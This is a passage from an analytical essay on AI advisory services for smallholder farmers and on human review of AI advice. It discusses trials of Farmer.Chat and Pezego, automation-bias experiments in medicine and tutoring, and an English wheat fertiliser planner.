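0.20 × 0.73 / (0.20 × 0.73 + 0.80 × 0.27) ≈ 0.40

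This doubtful farmer may reasonably keep preparing for late rain. A researcher who only counted how many farmers followed the forecast would wrongly record this as under-reliance. Burlig and colleagues could avoid that mistake because they knew what farmers had expected before the forecast.

They couldn't show how farmers deal with a wrong forecast, though. J-PAL reports that this one has been accurate in each of the past ten years, so a farmer who trusted it completely would have had no recent reason to regret it.

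AI monsoon forecasts have since reached far more people. In 2025, a programme led by the Indian government sent them to 38 million farmers, and they correctly predicted an unusual dry period early that summer. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) explains that farmers' circumstances differ too much for a forecaster to prescribe the best action, so the system gives probabilities and leaves the decision to the farmer. This is sensible, but the forecasts' accuracy and reach don't show what farmers did with them. Measuring that would require a comparison like the one in Telangana.

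### Farmer.Chat and its unfinished trials

Farmer.Chat, an app from the non-profit Digital Green, is closer to what most people would call an AI adviser. It is built on a large language model. A farmer or extension officer types or speaks a question, or sends a picture, and the app replies in a local language with advice on crops, livestock or the weather.

Pethe (2026), in *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, imagines a conversation with an app of this kind. A Kenyan farmer asks about her maize in Kikuyu and photographs the leaves. The app identifies fall armyworm, a caterpillar that devastates crops across Africa, and recommends a chemical spray that she can't afford. She could check the diagnosis by looking for caterpillars, but she has no equally easy way to check the choice of chemical. If she doesn't spray, it will be because of the price, not because she distrusts the app.

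Two large randomised trials are testing Farmer.Chat. Abate et al. (2025), in *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, describe the one in Kenya, which covers 600 villages in Nakuru County. The researchers assigned 150 villages by lot to each of four groups:

- farmers get the app and some help with phrasing questions
- farmers watch a video about a local farmer, meant to raise their aspirations
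- farmers get both the app and the video
- farmers get neither

The trial in Ethiopia also tests whether farmers should use the app themselves or rely on extension officers who use it. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2026), titled *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, describes a design with 317 villages. In 105 of them, nobody introduces the app. In another 106, the researchers train extension officers to use it. In the remaining 106, they also encourage the officers to sign up farmers. Comparing the two groups with trained officers should show what farmers gain from having the app themselves, on top of advice from an officer who uses it.

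As of early December 2026, both trials were still running and neither had reported results. The Kenyan trial ends in March 2027 and the Ethiopian one in January 2028.

Both trials, whose results are still to come, measure farmers' knowledge, but it is unclear from their public registrations whether farmers must answer without the app. A farmer who looks up the answers could score well without having learned anything. The Kenyan trial also measures decision-making capabilities. The Ethiopian trial measures farmers' confidence in their decisions, but confidence could easily rise among farmers who have stopped checking the advice. Neither registration lists rejecting wrong advice as an outcome.

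Both trials also measure whether farmers adopt improved practices, such as planting in rows. Experts already recommend these practices, so the measure can show whether the app spreads established advice. It can't show what farmers do when the app is wrong about a particular field, and by itself it can't distinguish a farmer who rejects a practice from one who can't afford it.

The Ethiopian researchers calculate that they can reliably detect a change in farm revenue of about 21% or more, so a worthwhile gain of 10% could look like no effect. Digital Green hopes for a bigger effect, a 30% rise in participating farmers' incomes by 2028, according to The Agency Fund's *Digital Green*.

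For now, the other evidence on Farmer.Chat comes from its users. 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) surveyed 450 users in Kenya, but it can't show how they would have farmed without the app. High, Singh and Nemes (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for Agricultural Extension*, concluded from a case study that the service makes advice easier to get and more personal, but still tends towards one-way communication with individuals. That fits Stone's worry that farmers who get private advice will learn less from each other. Since both trials assign whole villages, the researchers could test this by asking farmers what they had learned from their neighbours.

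A smaller Kenyan study raises the question of who benefits from the advice. J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a pilot in which farmers share a WhatsApp chatbot with "agripreneurs", local entrepreneurs who supply them with inputs and advice. The chatbot answers farming questions and sends out summaries of how people are using it. If the farmers buy more fertiliser, the researchers will need to find out whether the farmers needed it.

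### Wrong advice in other fields

None of these farm trials deliberately gives farmers wrong AI advice, so none can measure how often farmers would catch it. The experiments below did not involve farming, and most tested people's judgement on a screen.

Novices seem more likely than experts to follow wrong advice, but experts aren't always more accurate. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online panel to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. The AI model GPT-4 suggested an answer each time, and the researchers arranged for four of every 20 suggestions to be wrong. On those four, 75.5% of the non-tutors' answers were wrong, compared with 66.0% of the tutors'.

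These figures overstate the AI's influence, because non-tutors got 53.6% of the same questions wrong without AI, and tutors got 51.6% wrong. The wrong suggestions therefore added about 22 percentage points to the non-tutors' error rate and 14 to the tutors'.

The published figures also imply how often each group rejected right suggestions:

| | Wrong suggestions rejected (*s*) | Right suggestions rejected (*f*) | Final accuracy |
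| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tutors | 34% | 21% | 70% |
| Non-tutors | 25% | 13% | 74% |
| Accepting every suggestion | 0% | 0% | 80% |

The tutors caught more errors but spoiled even more good suggestions. Both groups would have done better by not checking. However, the tutors weren't especially expert. Their average age was 22, and without AI they were no more accurate than the panel. A farmer with thirty years' experience in one valley may have much more to add.

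Chen and colleagues also added written explanations to the suggestions. People took longer and followed wrong suggestions more often, but were not significantly more accurate. This supports Campagner and colleagues' warning about persuasive explanations.

### Changing when people see the advice

Asking people to judge before they see the AI's answer is a popular precaution, and Campagner and colleagues' medical studies made it look easy. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) complicates this with a small experiment that gave doctors 82 difficult hormone-related cases. Five doctors made a diagnosis, then saw the AI's and could revise their own. Six others saw the AI's diagnosis together with the case.

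Accuracy was similar, at 48–56% for the doctors who judged first and 45–62% for the others. But the final answers of the doctors who judged first agreed more with the AI's, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 for the others. Perhaps an AI answer feels like a correction when it arrives after the doctor has made a judgment. With so few doctors, and different people in each group, the difference may also be due to the individuals.

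Judging first may still be worthwhile on a farm for other reasons. The grower keeps practising, and a written record lets someone check later whether the grower's decisions improved when they changed their mind.

The AI could also withhold advice sometimes, for example when it is unsure. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 455 people who made eight decisions about personal finance. For some people, the AI gave no advice on two of the first six decisions. Everyone got advice on the last two. Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, acceptance of that advice was 53% if the AI had sometimes withheld advice and 38% if it hadn't. Among everyone else, acceptance was slightly lower after withholding, 68% compared with 73%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

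In this experiment, accepting the advice often made no difference to the quality of the decision. Each question had two equally good answers, and if a participant had already picked one in the last two decisions, the AI recommended the other. The experiment suggests a way to make confident people more receptive to advice. But because the AI never recommended a bad option, the results can't show whether they would also accept more of a tool's mistakes.

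### Keeping the judgements separate

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, another person decides without seeing the AI's answer, so nobody is asked to evaluate the AI's advice.

The researchers worked out how this would have performed on 10 existing datasets, which held more than 41,000 human decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and hotel reviews. On all 10, it was more accurate than showing the AI's advice to one person, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

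The improvement came from accepting more of the AI's right answers, but the arrangement was worse at catching its errors. When the AI was right and the first person disagreed with it, the tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time, while people who saw the AI's advice directly switched to its answer 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed, the tiebreaker rejected its answer 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who saw the advice and could keep their own view.

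The AI was right in 77% of cases. In those cases, separate judgements raised accuracy by 10.4 percentage points compared with ordinary advice, and in the other 23% they lowered it by 11.9 points. Per 100 decisions, that means about 8.0 fewer rejections of right answers and 2.7 more acceptances of wrong ones. Separate judgements are therefore worse than ordinary advice if accepting a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

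A green septoria signal could easily exceed that ratio, while for a red signal separate judgements usually look better. With a more accurate tool that was right 95% of the time, the threshold would rise from about 3 to about 17 if the two accuracy gaps stayed the same.

A farm could try this without special software. The grower inspects the wheat and writes down a decision before opening the app, then phones the agronomist only if the app disagrees. The agronomist would have to judge the field without looking at the same app. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, the tiebreaker had to step in for 22% to 49% of cases, which would mean a lot of phone calls in a busy week in May. The arrangement also needs people who are reasonably good at the task. In some tests on fake hotel reviews, where people working alone barely did better than chance, it did badly compared with AI advice with explanations.

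### Doctors who lost skill and trainees who gained it

These experiments don't show how months of using AI affect people's own judgement. The best-known evidence of a decline comes from a Polish study that Berger and colleagues cite when they warn of deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. The share of these unaided examinations in which doctors found a potentially precancerous growth fell from about 28% to 22%.

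In China, by contrast, medical trainees who had practised with AI later did better without it than trainees who had not. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 576 novices learned to judge from CT scans whether a lump in the lung was cancerous. In one, some trainees saw an AI's markings and estimates during a 25-minute workshop. They later judged 71.0% of scans correctly without AI, compared with 67.8% for trainees whose workshop had no AI. In the other, some trainees had the AI's help with 15 scans and then judged the next 15 without it. They got 87.7% of those right, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never had the AI's help.

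| | Polish doctors | Chinese trainees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skill at the start | Already doing the job | Novices, after a one-hour lecture |
| Time with AI | Months of routine work | A workshop on 10 scans, or help with 15 |
| Comparison | The same clinics before and after | Groups chosen by lot |
| Reason to pay attention | Ordinary clinical duty | Cash prizes for the top 3% |
| Unaided performance afterwards | Lower | Higher |

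The two results are compatible because a novice has little skill to lose and a lot to learn, while an experienced doctor has more to lose. The Chinese experiments are better evidence of cause because access to the AI was randomized. In Poland, something else may have changed at the same time, such as the doctors' workload or the mix of patients. But the Polish study is closer to how people use these tools in practice. He and colleagues tested their trainees soon after the AI's help ended, so we don't know how long the gain lasted.

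The trainees were also fairly good at rejecting errors. In the experiment with 15 assisted scans, they disagreed with the AI on 76% of the scans it got wrong and only 14% of those it got right. The non-tutors in Chen and colleagues' experiment were far worse at this, so inexperience alone doesn't explain who follows bad advice.

### What might carry over to a farm

He and colleagues think the trainees learned because the scan stayed in view beside the AI's estimate, so they could connect the two. They contrast this with research on chatbots that give complete solutions. In one such study, students who had used a chatbot for maths did worse once they no longer had access to it.

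Farm tools differ in whether they require the user to look at the crop. A farmer who photographs a sick leaf has to look at it, and can compare it with the diagnosis. A grower who gets a coloured disease signal can follow it without checking the plants. Photo diagnosis is therefore more likely to teach people something, at least if they look at the plant again after reading the answer.

The AI was right about 25 of the 30 test scans, and its estimates were good enough for the trainees to learn from. This is encouraging for farming, where growers may not find out the true answer until harvest, if at all. But a grower could also learn a tool's mistakes. If a disease model regularly underestimates the risk in a wet valley, a new grower there may come to think the valley is safe.

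People who learn from the same tool may also end up with the same blind spots. When He and colleagues took the majority answer of three trainees from the AI workshop, it was right 73.3% of the time, compared with the 79.7% expected if their errors had been independent. The shortfall was smaller for trainees whose workshop had no AI (70.5% compared with an expected 75.6%) and smaller still for trainees who had the AI's help while judging scans, so the problem depends on how people use the tool. In a village where everyone learned from the same app, a neighbour's second opinion might be less useful than it used to be.

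The biggest difference is that growers practise far less often. The trainees judged 30 scans in a single exercise, while a grower who makes four spray decisions a year would need more than seven years to make 30. The tool and the wheat varieties would probably have changed by then. Growers could get much more practice in winter by working through past seasons, first alone and then with the AI's answer beside them. Testing them straight afterwards would show only that they had learned something that day, so it would be better to test them the following May, without the tool.

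## Pilots in which an adviser checks AI advice before the farmer sees it

In most of the experiments on wrong advice, the person who saw the AI's answer also made the decision. In some farm services, an adviser reads the AI's answer first, and the farmer gets only what the adviser approves. A well-documented example is Pezego, a phone app for pest problems that extension officers and maize farmers have tried in Ghana. *Pezego-HITL* reports two tests of the app, one with simulated questions and no officers, and one with officers at training workshops.

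### From a photograph to an approved answer

Suppose a farmer near Ejura, in Ghana's Ashanti region, finds fall armyworm on her maize.

1. She photographs the insect and enters the crop, its growth stage and her location. The app identifies the pest and adds the local weather.
2. The software looks for a stored answer to a similar report. If it finds one, it skips the next three steps.
3. The software turns the report into a query and searches a database of registered pesticides.
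4. A language model drafts advice from the search results, the number of larvae per plant, the growth stage and the forecast. Its instructions forbid any chemical that the search didn't return.
5. The software checks the draft against a list of rules. Ghana must have registered the pesticide, the dose must be safe for the growth stage, and no regional ban may apply. A draft that breaks a rule goes back for rewriting.
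6. A local extension officer approves the draft or edits it.
7. The software stores the approved answer for reuse.

To decide whether a stored answer is close enough, the software gives it a score:

score = 0.6 × geographic match + 0.4 × similarity of the damage descriptions

It reuses the answer if the score is at least 0.83. The score is zero unless the crop, the pest and the broad growth stage all match exactly.

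Location weighs heavily in this formula. If both measures run from 0 to 1, a report from the same place starts with 0.6 and needs a text similarity of only 0.575 to pass. Two farmers in one district who describe quite different amounts of damage could therefore get the same advice. The researchers tried thresholds from 0.70 to 0.95 and found that with lower thresholds the system reused more answers but risked breaking more rules.

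The formula also does not include the weather, although the model uses the forecast when it drafts new advice. If rain is due tomorrow, the farmer in Ejura could receive spraying advice that an officer approved for a dry week.

### Does anyone check a reused answer?

In the simulated test, the software answered 739 of 1,240 questions (59.6%) with stored answers that had already been approved. *Pezego-HITL* is inconsistent about whether an officer would see those cases again. It says the app sends a stored answer to the farmer immediately, while officers review only new drafts. But it also says stored answers reduce the number of edits officers make, which implies that officers see them.

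The first version seems more likely, because the researchers also report that stored answers arrive in under a second. In that case, an officer approved the answer for another farmer's field, and nobody checks whether it suits this one. If the second version is right, officers still have to read every answer, and reuse saves them only some editing.

Farmers may even see new advice before an officer does. The researchers describe officers verifying advice before it reaches the farmer, but Mutus Tech, the company behind the app, writes in *AI pest detection as an optional crop-health signal* that most identifications arrive in under 30 seconds and that officers "can verify or correct" them. In their own questionnaire, the researchers asked farmers how easy it was to assign a report to an officer and whether it helped to be notified once the officer had checked it. Both questions suggest that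 the farmer has to request the check and may already have an answer by the time it happens.

### The simulated test

For the simulation, the researchers ran the 1,240 made-up pest reports through five versions of the system. A larger language model then checked each answer against the safety rules and failed any that broke even one.

| Version | Share obeying every rule | Share with a free, downloadable model | Time within which 95% of answers arrived |
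| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model alone | 0.62 | 0.44 | 8.4 seconds |
| With a text search of reference documents | 0.71 | 0.53 | 12.1 seconds |
| With database queries | 0.83 | 0.68 | 14.8 seconds |
| With automated criticism and rewriting | 0.89 | 0.79 | 28.6 seconds |
| Full system, with stored answers | 0.94 | 0.86 | 12.9 seconds |

(The times are for the commercial model in the second column.)

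The language model on its own broke a rule in 38% of its answers, so it should not advise farmers on pesticides without further checks. Most of the improvement came from ordinary software. A database can show whether a country has registered a chemical for a crop, while a text search may return a passage about the right chemical but the wrong crop.

No officer reviewed the new answers in this test, so it can't show how much live review would add. If 89% of the 501 new answers followed the rules, as in the version without storage, about 97% of the stored ones must have followed them to bring the total to 94%. So the stored answers probably followed the rules more often than the new ones, but an answer can follow every rule and still recommend a treatment that the crop doesn't need.

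The times in the table also exclude how long the officer takes to approve a draft. Before they had the app, 70% of the officers took between 2 and 24 hours to advise a farmer on a pest. If a draft waits half a day for approval, the farmer won't notice that it was written 16 seconds faster.

### What officers changed in 135 reports

The second test used 135 reports that officers created and then reviewed at training workshops. They approved 102 of the AI's drafts without changes and made only trivial changes to another 14. The researchers count these 116 (86%) as accepted. The officers changed the substance of the other 19 (14%).

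Officers changed the choice or dose of pesticide in 16 of the 19 drafts they edited. They added brand names that local shops sell, such as Attack and Emastar, or gave the dose as 30–40 millilitres per knapsack sprayer. In nine drafts they changed the safety advice, such as what protective clothing to wear, how long to stay out of a sprayed field, and keeping the chemical away from water. In nine they added advice on inspecting or weeding the field, such as walking it in a zigzag and looking for larvae in the morning or evening. Some drafts needed more than one kind of change. On average, the officers changed about 38% of the words in the drafts they edited.

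Many of these edits made advice that was already correct easier to use. A farmer with a knapsack sprayer and no measuring equipment needs a dose per knapsack, and with a brand name she knows what to ask for in the shop. But the developers could add much of this local knowledge to the database, which would leave officers with less to contribute.

### Why 116 approvals prove little

The researchers treat the officers' decisions as the correct answers. This assumes that the officers caught every error, but a test of human review should check whether they did.

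As with any count of overrides, the 86% acceptance rate doesn't show how carefully anyone checked. Suppose the officers never changed a draft that was already right:

| Share of wrong drafts that officers noticed | Wrong drafts among the 135 | Wrong drafts approved | Share of approved advice that was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 19 | 0 | 0% |
| Half | 38 | 19 | 16% |
| A quarter | 76 | 57 | 49% |

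In every row, the officers accept 116 drafts and change 19. The number of wrong drafts could also be below 19, because adding a brand name to good advice counts as a substantive change.

In a survey of the 30 officers, 46.7% agreed that they had noticed cases in which the AI made a mistake. The researchers misread this result when they write that officers noticed mistakes or mismatches with local guidelines "in nearly half of the cases". The survey doesn't show how often officers noticed mistakes, because an officer could agree with the statement after seeing one mistake in 50 reports or 25. Another 30% of the officers disagreed, perhaps because they reviewed better drafts or missed the errors.

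The researchers could have learned much more by planting errors. A training workshop is an ideal place to do this because no farmer is waiting for the advice. They could have put a banned pesticide into some drafts and a tenfold dose into others, counted how many errors the officers caught, and then revealed the answers. Thirty planted errors would give only a rough estimate of the catch rate, but it would still be far more informative than the acceptance rate. If officers caught 24 of the 30, for example, the true rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 90%.

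The workshop also made careful checking unusually easy. The officers knew the cases because they had created the reports themselves, and they had no queue of farmers waiting. They may also have wanted to make a good impression. An officer at the end of a long day in the field might approve more drafts and catch fewer errors, which would look like an improvement because the acceptance rate would rise.

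The researchers also used the 135 reports to test the language model that judged the simulation. It flagged 16 of the 19 drafts that officers had changed and 2 of the 116 they had accepted. The model therefore agreed with the officers on 130 of the 135 reports, or about 96%, but the published accuracy is 91.9%. The published kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is 0.77, while the counts give 0.84. One set of numbers must be wrong, although the published figures are less favorable to the model than the counts.

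Even 96% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that approved everything would have agreed with the officers 86% of the time. Agreement also can't show which errors the officers missed, since a judge that missed the same errors would agree with them more often.

The people who ran these tests also had an interest in the results. Three of the eight authors list Mutus Tech as their affiliation. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Mutus Tech* (2026), one of them, Qing Xue, is the company's product manager, and the corresponding author, Po Yang of the University of Sheffield, had been its scientific adviser. The company was preparing to launch its tools and looking for investment. A British innovation award supported the adaptation of Pezego for Ghana, with the company and both authors' universities as partners, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *SmartPest-Ghana*.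 The authors nevertheless declare no competing interests. These ties are a good reason for another team to run the test with planted errors, though they don't make the figures wrong.

### Services that answer without waiting for an adviser

In most current services, an extension agent or agronomist checks the AI's advice before farmers get it, according to a World Bank article republished by eTrade for all. The largest set of pilots with published lessons, the Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP), did not work this way. The Gates Foundation funded the two-year, $4 million project, and the German development agency GIZ ran it. Five groups of organisations built AI advice services for farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. One of these services was Farmer.Chat, which is now in two large trials.

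*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary bean farmer in Kenya who phones to ask when to plant. The software transcribes her Swahili question, translates it into English, fetches a weather forecast, finds planting advice in a library of documents, drafts an answer, translates it back into Swahili and reads it aloud. She hears it 5 to 8 seconds later, too soon for an adviser to have read it first.

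People still do some checking in these services before the AI generates its advice. Qualified staff remove outdated or irrelevant material from the library, which may hold more than 100 sources. Agronomists in Kenya and India also wrote reference answers to 114 test questions, some taken from the 28,896 that users had asked. They graded several language models' answers to these questions and rated them all very highly.

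This spreads an expert's time much further, since one hour spent on a planting guide can improve thousands of answers. But even with good documents, the software can retrieve the wrong passage, invent a detail or misunderstand the question. Collis and colleagues describe a Hindi pronunciation of "mushroom" that became "mosquitoes" in the English translation. A farmer who asks about mushrooms and hears about mosquitoes will notice the error. She is much less likely to notice a wrong dose for the right pest, so an officer's time is better spent checking doses than catching obvious misunderstandings.

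The agronomists also found it hard to write questions with a single right answer. The best advice often depends on what grew in the field last year, how much fertiliser it has already had and what the farmer can afford. An officer reading a draft at a desk may know none of this. So officers can reliably check a draft against the pesticide register, but they need information from the farmer to judge whether it suits the field.

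Mshauri, another of the five services, shows how easily a service can lose its human check. Its first version, in Malawi, was for support agents who would look up answers for farmers. The Kenyan version answers farmers directly over WhatsApp. Farmers get advice more quickly and easily this way, but they no longer have an agent there to question a strange answer.

### Satisfied farmers in Kenya and Bihar

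The research firm 60 Decibels surveyed 824 farmers and 20 agents who had used the AIEP services. *Disrupting agricultural advisory utilizing generative AI* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2025) reports an average net promoter score of 60. The score is the percentage of users who would eagerly recommend a service minus the percentage who would not. Comparable digital services scored 26 in Kenya and 40 in Bihar.

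The users evidently liked services that had no officer in the loop, but this is weak evidence that the advice was right, because farmers can be pleased with a quick, polite answer and never find out that it was wrong. The users were also unusual, in that about 30% had a university, polytechnic or other higher qualification and 78% had a smartphone. Many people the researchers phoned didn't remember the service, so the survey probably over-represents those who found it memorable.

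The complaints may be more informative than the score. A third of the farmers found the information hard to understand. Of those who hadn't acted on the advice, half blamed a lack of money or of supplies in the shops. The Ghanaian officers' edits addressed these problems when they named a product that local shops sell or converted a dose into knapsack sprayer loads. Such edits are a better reason to involve officers than the claim that they catch dangerous errors, which nobody has tested.

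### How much can one officer read?

Kenya has about one extension officer for every 1,000 farmers. Suppose an officer takes 3 minutes to read and approve a draft and 10 minutes to correct one. If 14% of drafts need correcting, as in the Ghanaian workshops, the average is about 4 minutes per draft. The last column assumes that officers never see reused answers and that reuse is as common as in the simulation.

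| Questions a week from 1,000 farmers | Hours a week if an officer reads every answer | Hours a week if an officer reads only new drafts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 6.7 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 13.3 | 5.4 |
| 1,000 | 66.7 | 26.9 |

The reading times are guesses, but other guesses would give a similar pattern. An officer could check every answer if each farmer asked a few questions a year, but if each asked one a week, the checking alone would take longer than a full working week.

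Present use is probably closer to the first row. Digital Green, the charity behind Farmer.Chat, has collected more than 2.2 million questions, and the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* reports that the charity's chatbot has reached 460,000 farmers and extension workers. That is about five questions each. If they had asked them all within a year, every 1,000 users would have sent about 90 a week. So full review is feasible now, but would become impossible if the services became as popular as their developers hope.

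Many officers also serve more than 1,000 farmers. Ghana's agriculture ministry put the national ratio at 1,850 farmers per officer in 2018, according to MyJoyOnline. That ratio would nearly double the hours in the table. The officers in the Pezego pilot support an average of 1,481 farmers each.

When armyworm spreads through a district, hundreds of farmers may send nearly identical reports in the same week. Reusing an approved answer is most helpful then, but also most dangerous, because if an officer has approved a wrong dose, the software can send it to all of them before anyone notices. With individual review, a second officer might catch what the first had missed, but correcting a stored answer also benefits everyone who asks later. A sensible compromise would be to send an officer every tenth reuse of an answer, and every reuse in which the weather or the damage differs a lot from the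 original case.

The budget for human review is also tight. According to the World Bank article, services that combine AI with human advice have cut the cost of extension from around $5 per farmer a year to under $1. For 1,000 farmers, that leaves less than $1,000 a year. Even if the software were free, this would pay a reviewer at most about $2.90 an hour at 100 questions a week, and less than 30 cents an hour at 1,000 questions a week. At that cost, a service can't pay someone to read each answer unless farmers rarely use it.

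More personal advice takes longer to check because there are more messages. In India, the non-profit Precision Development is testing PaddyAI, which drafts phone messages for coffee farmers. Agronomists supervise the messages before they go out. Precision Development's *AI in Digital Advisory Generation* describes the aim of moving from tens of groups with thousands of farmers in each to thousands of groups with tens in each. If 50,000 farmers form 20 groups, an agronomist who spends 2 minutes on each group's message finishes in 40 minutes. If they form 2,000 groups, the same work takes about 67 hours. The agronomist would then have to check a sample of the messages or the instructions the AI uses to write them.

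Precision Development compared AI-written messages with human-written ones in a randomised test. In its preliminary results, farmers listened to slightly more of each call when the message was AI-written. This doesn't show that the AI-written advice was correct, because farmers could listen just as long to a wrong message.

### Safer advice, but no better judgement

Before they had Pezego, 24 of the 36 farmers who answered a survey in the Ghanaian pilot had dealt with pests by buying chemicals from a local shop without advice. For them, an answer that includes a registered pesticide, a safe dose and the right protective clothing is a big improvement, even if the officer only glanced at it. The database and the rule check probably provide most of that protection. The officer adds local knowledge and gives farmers someone to call. The officer's involvement may also satisfy the law where pesticide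 advice requires a licence.

The arrangement does much less for the farmer's own judgement. Officers can learn from the AI's draft, its reasoning and their own corrections, while the farmer sees only a finished answer with an officer's approval on it. In the survey, 34 of the 36 farmers agreed that knowing an officer had checked the report made them trust the advice more. That trust is reasonable if the officer read the draft and understood the case, but the approval encourages over-reliance if the officer gave it without reading the draft, or gave it months ago for another field.

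Pezego also gives the farmer little opportunity to correct the plan. She supplies a photograph and some facts about the crop, but *Pezego-HITL* describes no step in which she can object that she has no sprayer or that her goats graze beside the field. The nitrogen planner for English wheat starts from the constraints the grower reports. A Ghanaian farmer can phone the officer from the app, which may well solve the problem, but each call uses some of the time the software was supposed to save.

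Officers could also lose skill. In the pilot, 27 of the 30 officers normally identified pests by eye, from experience. If they spend several seasons approving the app's identifications, they could get out of practice, as Bainbridge warned of industrial plant operators. Naming the pest before they see the app's answer would help prevent this.

With small changes, the app could help farmers learn too. It could show what the officer changed and why, or ask the farmer to count larvae on a few plants and then show her the number at which spraying starts to pay. The plans for the Ghanaian version include showing farmers such thresholds. Dutch wheat growers learned to manage without EPIPRE partly by making counts like these. A farmer who knows the threshold can check the app's next answer herself, even if no officer has read it.

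## Pilots in which the grower changes the plan

Growers have more say in the nitrogen planner for English winter wheat than Ghanaian farmers have in Pezego. A model sets a plan at sowing, and growers can then explain in ordinary words why part of it won't work. *Grower-in-the-loop AI for Deployable Precision Fertilisation in Sustainable Agriculture*, from November 2026, reports what happened when growers used the planner for one spring.

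### How the model chooses a nitrogen rate

The model predicts a field's yield at three nitrogen rates: 0, 144 and 288 kilograms a hectare. Its predictions draw on 402 past yield curves from Broadbalk, a long-running fertiliser experiment in Hertfordshire. The software fits a curve through the three predicted yields and picks the rate that gives the highest value of

*Y*(*N*) − (*ρ*/1000) × *N*

Here *N* is the nitrogen rate in kilograms per hectare, *Y*(*N*) is the predicted yield in tonnes per hectare, and *ρ* is the number of kilograms of grain that would pay for one kilogram of nitrogen. If nitrogen costs £1 per kilogram and wheat sells for £200 per tonne, *ρ* is 5. The yields in this table are made up to illustrate the rule.

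| Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Predicted yield (t/ha) | Yield minus nitrogen cost, *ρ* = 5 | Yield minus nitrogen cost, *ρ* = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 | 7.9 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| 160 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| 200 | 8.8 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| 240 | 8.9 | 7.7 | 6.5 |

The best of these rates is 200 kilograms when *ρ* is 5 and 160 when it is 10. Real prices have moved this much in Britain, where the ratio rose from 4.1 in January 2020 to 10.7 in January 2023, according to calculations by two members of the team in *Accurate prediction is not profitable advice* (Wang and Yang, 2026).

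Profit changes very little near the best rate. In the table, applying 40 kilograms too much or too little lowers profit by £20 a hectare, the value of 0.1 tonnes of grain. On the measured curves, Wang and Yang found that a 20-kilogram error typically lowered profit by the value of 0.023 tonnes, less than £5. So a system can usually let a grower change the total by 20 kilograms with almost no loss of profit, even if the grower is wrong.

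The rule also assigns every tonne of wheat the same value, regardless of protein content. Flour millers typically want at least 13% protein, and protein rises with nitrogen, so a grower of milling wheat has a good reason to want more nitrogen than the rule recommends.

The model also isn't clearly better than RB209, the free standard British guide to fertiliser rates, which adjusts for soil, previous crop and expected yield but not for prices. When Wang and Yang compared RB209 with six prediction models on the Broadbalk curves, RB209 was more profitable than all of them at normal prices (*ρ* of 6 or less). The models did better only when nitrogen was very expensive. A grower who prefers RB209 to a model's rate in a normal year may therefore be right.

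To improve on the raw model, the planner pulls its predictions towards a long-run average before choosing a rate. On past Broadbalk seasons this cut the typical loss by 24%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Results from a second experiment, at Woburn in Bedfordshire, depend on the analysis. Wang and Yang report a 43% cut in the typical loss there (P = 0.034), while in the November paper, which compares whole seasons, the cut is 24% and not significant (P = 0.79). Comparing seasons is more cautious because all the plots in a season share the same weather.

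These tests probably also make the model look better than it is, because its inputs include rainfall, sunshine and temperature up to July, which nobody knows when sowing wheat the previous autumn.

### Eighteen changes in one spring

England had 170% of its usual rainfall in February 2026, and saturated soils kept machinery off some fields. A grower who couldn't spread the first dose could tell the planner. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, received the grower's message, the current plan and a summary of the weather, then proposed new doses and dates. The season's total could not exceed the original recommendation, and no single dose could exceed the maximum the grower had set. An agronomist confirmed, changed or rejected each proposal before the grower received it.

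The researchers logged 18 changes at four sites: a farm growing milling wheat, a farm growing feed wheat, and two commercially run trials, C1 and C2.

| Reason for the change | Number | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weather | 6 | Wet soil ruled out a February dose, so the plan merged or postponed doses |
| Machinery | 4 | A single dose above 100 kg/ha was unworkable, so the plan used smaller ones |
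| Cost or budget | 4 | Manure and slurry replaced some bought nutrients |
| Protein | 3 | Milling wheat needed late nitrogen, so the plan kept or restored it |
| Language model's error | 1 | The model treated milling wheat as feed wheat |

Growers made seventeen of the changes because of practical constraints and, according to the researchers, did not dispute the predicted yield response in any of them. The researchers conclude that practicality limits precise fertiliser use as much as prediction accuracy does. The log is good evidence that growers have information unavailable to the model, such as whether a tractor will sink, but weaker evidence that they agreed with the model's predictions.

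One reason is that growers were asked about their needs and planned field operations, not whether they believed the yield curve. In FARMSCAPE, by contrast, farmers compared the simulator's results with seasons they remembered. Another reason is that the researchers logged a grower's statement only if it led to a proposed change. A grower who asked for more nitrogen than the ceiling allowed might not appear in the log.

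One of the changes also looks very much like a disagreement about the plan's nitrogen total. The grower on the feed-wheat farm asked for a new calculation using RB209 and the farm's own soil, and the total then fell by 18.2%. The grower may have been trying to save money, but was still asking for a second opinion on how much nitrogen the crop needed.

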